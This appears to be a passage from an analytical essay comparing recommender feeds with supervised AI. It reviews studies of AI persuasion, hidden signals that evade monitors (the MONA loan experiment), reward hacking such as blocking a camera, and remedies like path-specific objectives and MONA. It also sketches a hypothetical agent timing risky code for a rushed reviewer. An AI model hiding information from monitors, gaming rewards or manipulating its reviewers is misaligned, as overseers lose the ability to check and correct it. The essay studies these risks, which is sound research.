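The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited its speed and length. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

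An overseer who reads an AI agent's long reports faces a similarly large number of claims. If the volume of claims persuades people, a company could partly protect its reviewers by capping the length of those reports. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger to human auditors but did not test it. Unlike auditors, their participants had no duty to find faults. Because the models were instructed to persuade, the experiments measure their ability to do so and don't show whether training on approval would lead a system to use that ability.

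These effects are large compared with any that experiments have found for feeds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used a similar scale in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, and their figures imply a standard deviation of about 27 points. By that rough conversion, one conversation with the AI moved people's opinions by almost half a standard deviation, compared with 0.12 standard deviations for seven weeks of X's algorithm.

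However, most of the AI's effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. It had fallen to 1.9 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Such fading protects an overseer less than it protects a feed's users. An overseer may have to decide only once whether to approve a piece of code, a few minutes after reading a report, so an effect that lasts only an afternoon could still affect the decision.

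### Knowledge of people

Russell expects systems to be much better at changing people if they have more information about them than a list of clicks. A language model can draw on a great deal of information about psychology, and its users also tell it about themselves.

The evidence on AI persuasion is less alarming than one might expect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect. Instructions to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Two psychological techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

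Language models have an advantage over feeds here, but it comes more from what they can say about a subject than from what they know about the listener. Personal knowledge may matter more for flattery, which depends on what the user already believes. The simulated chatbots that learned to target 2 per cent of their users needed only a few clues to identify those users.

Changing what people do may also require different methods from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions, giving their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Factual argument was the least effective of eight strategies, at 16.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies was the most effective,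 at 23.7.

The AI versions that changed the most opinions did not win the most petition signatures. One experiment compared only 15 versions and the other only eight, so the researchers could have missed a modest correlation. Still, an overseer's approval is an action, so studies of opinion may be a poor guide to how easily an AI system could obtain it. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition. By analogy, a reviewer already inclined to approve may be most at risk.

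### How many people, how often, and how alert

People interact with their feeds more often than overseers interact with most AI systems. Russell speaks of hundreds of nudges a day, while a reviewer might read a dozen reports. This difference weakens the analogy as a warning about slow changes in what people want.

The small number of overseers also affects what carries over from feeds. In the worked example of the man and the two topics, an experimenter needed about 15,000 users on each plan to detect a lasting rise of one click per hundred items. A company with forty expert reviewers has far too few for an AI system to learn such slow methods by trial and error. But a chatbot trained on ratings from the public can learn from as many people as a feed can, and the methods it learns may also work on reviewers. Each success also matters more when there are few overseers, because misleading the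 one engineer who approves a release could affect everyone who uses the product, while misleading one user of a feed brings only a few clicks.

Knowing that they are judging a machine may not be enough to make overseers harder to influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved people by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying it was AI, but almost everyone had realised that it was AI anyway. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, and moved by only 6.3 points.

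An overseer could not get the same help against a system that had learned in training to manipulate people, because no written instruction would exist. General suspicion may partly substitute for it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings cut political persuasion by 48 per cent across two experiments with 3,208 people, and that general warnings worked about as well as specific ones.

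Other warnings have failed. The labels that Salvi and colleagues put on sponsored books had no significant effect on what people chose. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but left them just as likely to follow its advice about their personal conflicts. Perhaps people more readily resist a machine that argues with them than one that agrees. If so, that is bad for oversight, because an AI system trying to get its work approved will mostly tell the reviewer that things went well.

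Alertness therefore weakens the warning by about half in the favourable experiments and hardly at all in the others. None of these experiments tested professional reviewers, who have more practice and more reason to be careful.

### Concealment

A feed can hide little of what it does from the company, because engineers can list every post it showed and recalculate every score, and it gives no explanations that could be false. But it can influence users without their noticing, even if it hides nothing. In the book experiment, people were worst at spotting the sponsored books when the system only changed the order.

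An AI system can also hide information in what it writes. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewriting. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time.

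Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The summary for a Welsh teacher with almost no money left after expenses was reassuring. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary emphasised how little money the applicant had left.

In one run of this experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the nationality in its tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that training can produce hidden signals that a monitor misses, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitoring caused the hiding.

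Overseers can't rely on spotting manipulative language either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A monitor that counted such techniques could therefore pass a system that was strongly influencing its overseers. On concealment, the difference between feeds and supervised AI makes the warning stronger.

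### Whether the system plans

Shah's main objection to the analogy, in reply to Vendrov and Nixon, was that the core concern in alignment is a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in situations nobody has seen before. Recommenders don't do this, so he expected few lessons from them and thought it would be better to work on alignment directly.

A feed can learn that one-sided posts make people click more in later weeks, but only after this has happened with many users, and the evidence is in the company's logs. But an AI agent that needs a reviewer to approve its code could read the team calendar, see that she has a flight at five, and submit the riskiest part at half past four. It may never have done anything like this in training, so its engineers would have no earlier cases to learn from.

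The algorithm Russell described to the World Economic Forum has no model of people, yet it learns to choose whatever yields the most clicks in the long run. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender had no model of a person either, and it learned a sequence of recommendations that an observer would take for a plan.

Selection can also improve persuasion in real conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. The method works much like a recommender, except that a language model writes the items. Selection raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Across the open models, it also made false claims slightly more common, although nobody had rewarded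 falsehood.

Russell's answer shows that a system can learn to influence people without understanding them or intending to. That is enough to explain how graders were misled in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the model didn't need a plan to learn which arguments won approval. It doesn't show that we can learn anything from feeds about systems that do plan. The simulated recommender learned its tactic through repeated trials on users who all followed the same rules.

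Shah's objection is right that feeds are weak evidence about AI agents. Even if a company found that its feed had learned to change users to get more clicks later, it would be weak evidence of what an agent would do in a situation it had never met. But his objection is no reason to worry less about agents, because their ability to plan makes the danger greater as well as making feeds a poorer guide to it. Shah also distinguished feeds that polarise people by accident from tools built to persuade. He was confident that people could eventually build such tools if they tried, and the persuasion experiments have since borne him out.

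### Scoring an action as if it had changed nobody

If feeds and AI under supervision share a problem, a remedy for one should work for the other. Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives for both in 2022, which makes these objectives a good test.

The proposal concerns what the researchers call delicate parts of the world, where it is hard to write down what would be good and easy for deliberate action to do harm. A user's political views are delicate because it may be wrong for a company to rank them from better to worse. The program that computes a system's reward is delicate because a system that alters it may no longer be penalised for doing so. A share price can be delicate because the law forbids manipulating it.

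The remedy is to give an action no credit for anything it achieves by changing the delicate part. If a is the action and Z is the delicate part, ordinary training uses the score

U(a, Z after a)

and the path-specific version uses

U(a, Z after a default action)

For a feed, Z would be the user's views, and the default could be random posts, as in one of the scores Farquhar and colleagues tried in the news simulation.

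The paper illustrates this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its options as though the person will stay where he is, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

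The method would give the program no incentive to lower the standards of the editor who marks translations. But if she were tired after a bad night, the program could still take advantage of that, as the agent takes advantage of a clear path. The method therefore deals with the lasting changes that Russell describes but doesn't stop the program from exploiting existing weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery.

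It is also hard to apply, because someone has to estimate how the delicate part would have developed by default. Experiments alone can provide that estimate only for effects a single step ahead, so beyond that engineers need a simulator or further assumptions. Removing the incentive also does not prevent accidental change, as the drifting users in the news simulation showed. The content that most interests a user might also radicalise him. In the same way, the translations that read most smoothly might make an editor forget about accuracy.

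### Approval in place of results

Shah is the senior author of the other remedy, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues named MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward, r_I, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, r_A:

action chosen = the a that maximises r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The overseer must judge the system's actions without seeing how they turn out. The system can then learn actions that bring good results later, but only if a person can see in advance why they should.

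In the example of the woman choosing between a funny clip and a long series, myopic training preferred the clip, with 0.9 expected views to the episode's 0.2. Under MONA, an editor who thinks the series is worth starting might add 2 points to the episode, so that it wins by 2.2 to 0.9. The calculation leaves out the woman's later visits, so a feed could not gain by making her keener on the app.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks.

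| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor programs that passed them | Scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without nationality, then decide | Passed on nationality through tone | Decided about as well as possible without nationality |
| Push one of two blocks into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera with one block, then pushed in both | Pushed in one block |

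MONA did not need to detect the cheating in any of these tasks. In the two tasks with language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second.

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based their approval of each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model then decided the loan, and the model went back to signalling nationality. A company that adopted MONA for its feed, but kept whichever approval rule brought the most return visits in A/B tests, would indirectly make approval depend on results again.

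MONA can keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved that move in advance, so a MONA-trained program would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought were too weak to justify losing such strategies. They recommended it for systems whose strategies people can no longer check. Even then, engineers have to divide the work into steps small enough for a person to judge, which could severely limit a very capable system.

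MONA fits Russell's story about feeds well because it would remove the incentive for slow change. The MONA paper describes the proposal to reward a feed for predicted clicks, based on the user's original opinions, as a special case of MONA in which real clicks count for nothing. But the method fits the evidence on graders badly. The deceptions found in those experiments, flattery and misleading arguments, work in a single step, and the paper says MONA cannot prevent them. It also proves that a system trained this way still has an incentive to influence its own approval, for example by making a plan look better than it is.

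MONA also doesn't rule out Shah's deliberate planner. It stops training from rewarding multi-step schemes, but a system that acquired its own aims in some other way could still pursue such a scheme.

### Why most cures for reward tampering fail for feeds

Remedies can also carry over in the other direction, from reward tampering to feeds. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues collected several ways to stop a system from tampering with a reward function that it learns about as it works. Kasirzadeh and Evans examined four of them and concluded that three cannot work for feeds.

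Those three assume uninformativity, meaning that what people really want has no direct effect on what the system observes next. The program that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid meets this condition because it observes the same grid whichever stones its user prefers. A feed cannot meet it because its observations are mostly records of clicks, which depend on what the user wants. If engineers hid the clicks, the feed could not learn which posts succeed.

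In this respect, many supervised AI systems are more like the feed than the grid. People who talk to a chatbot reveal what they want in almost every message, so the same three remedies would probably fail for chatbots too. The remedies are more likely to work where a system never receives its graders' reactions, such as when a company collects ratings of finished work and keeps them out of the system's later inputs.

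The fourth remedy, already mentioned, is to reward the feed for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans think it might work, but only if someone solves a problem that is still open. Suppose a woman clicks on 5 per cent of political posts, then an election catches her interest and she clicks on 30 per cent. If engineers froze the model before the election, the feed's reward for each political post stays at 0.05, so it keeps showing her very few. If they retrain the model on her recent clicks, the reward rises to 0.30 and she gets what she wants. But the reward would also rise to 0.30 if the feed itself had spent months making her angry about politics, so the feed would again be rewarded for changing her.

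To avoid this, engineers would have to know how her interests would have developed without the feed, but they can't tell from her clicks whether the feed changed them. Kasirzadeh and Evans see Carroll and colleagues' work on this problem as progress but not a solution.

AI companies face the same choice with overseers. Ratings collected in advance give a chatbot no reason to change the people who supplied them, but they go out of date. Suppose code reviewers learn in March that a common way of storing passwords is unsafe. A reward model from January will still score it highly, so the company needs new ratings. The reviewers who supply them will have spent two months reading the chatbot's code and its explanations of why that code is good.
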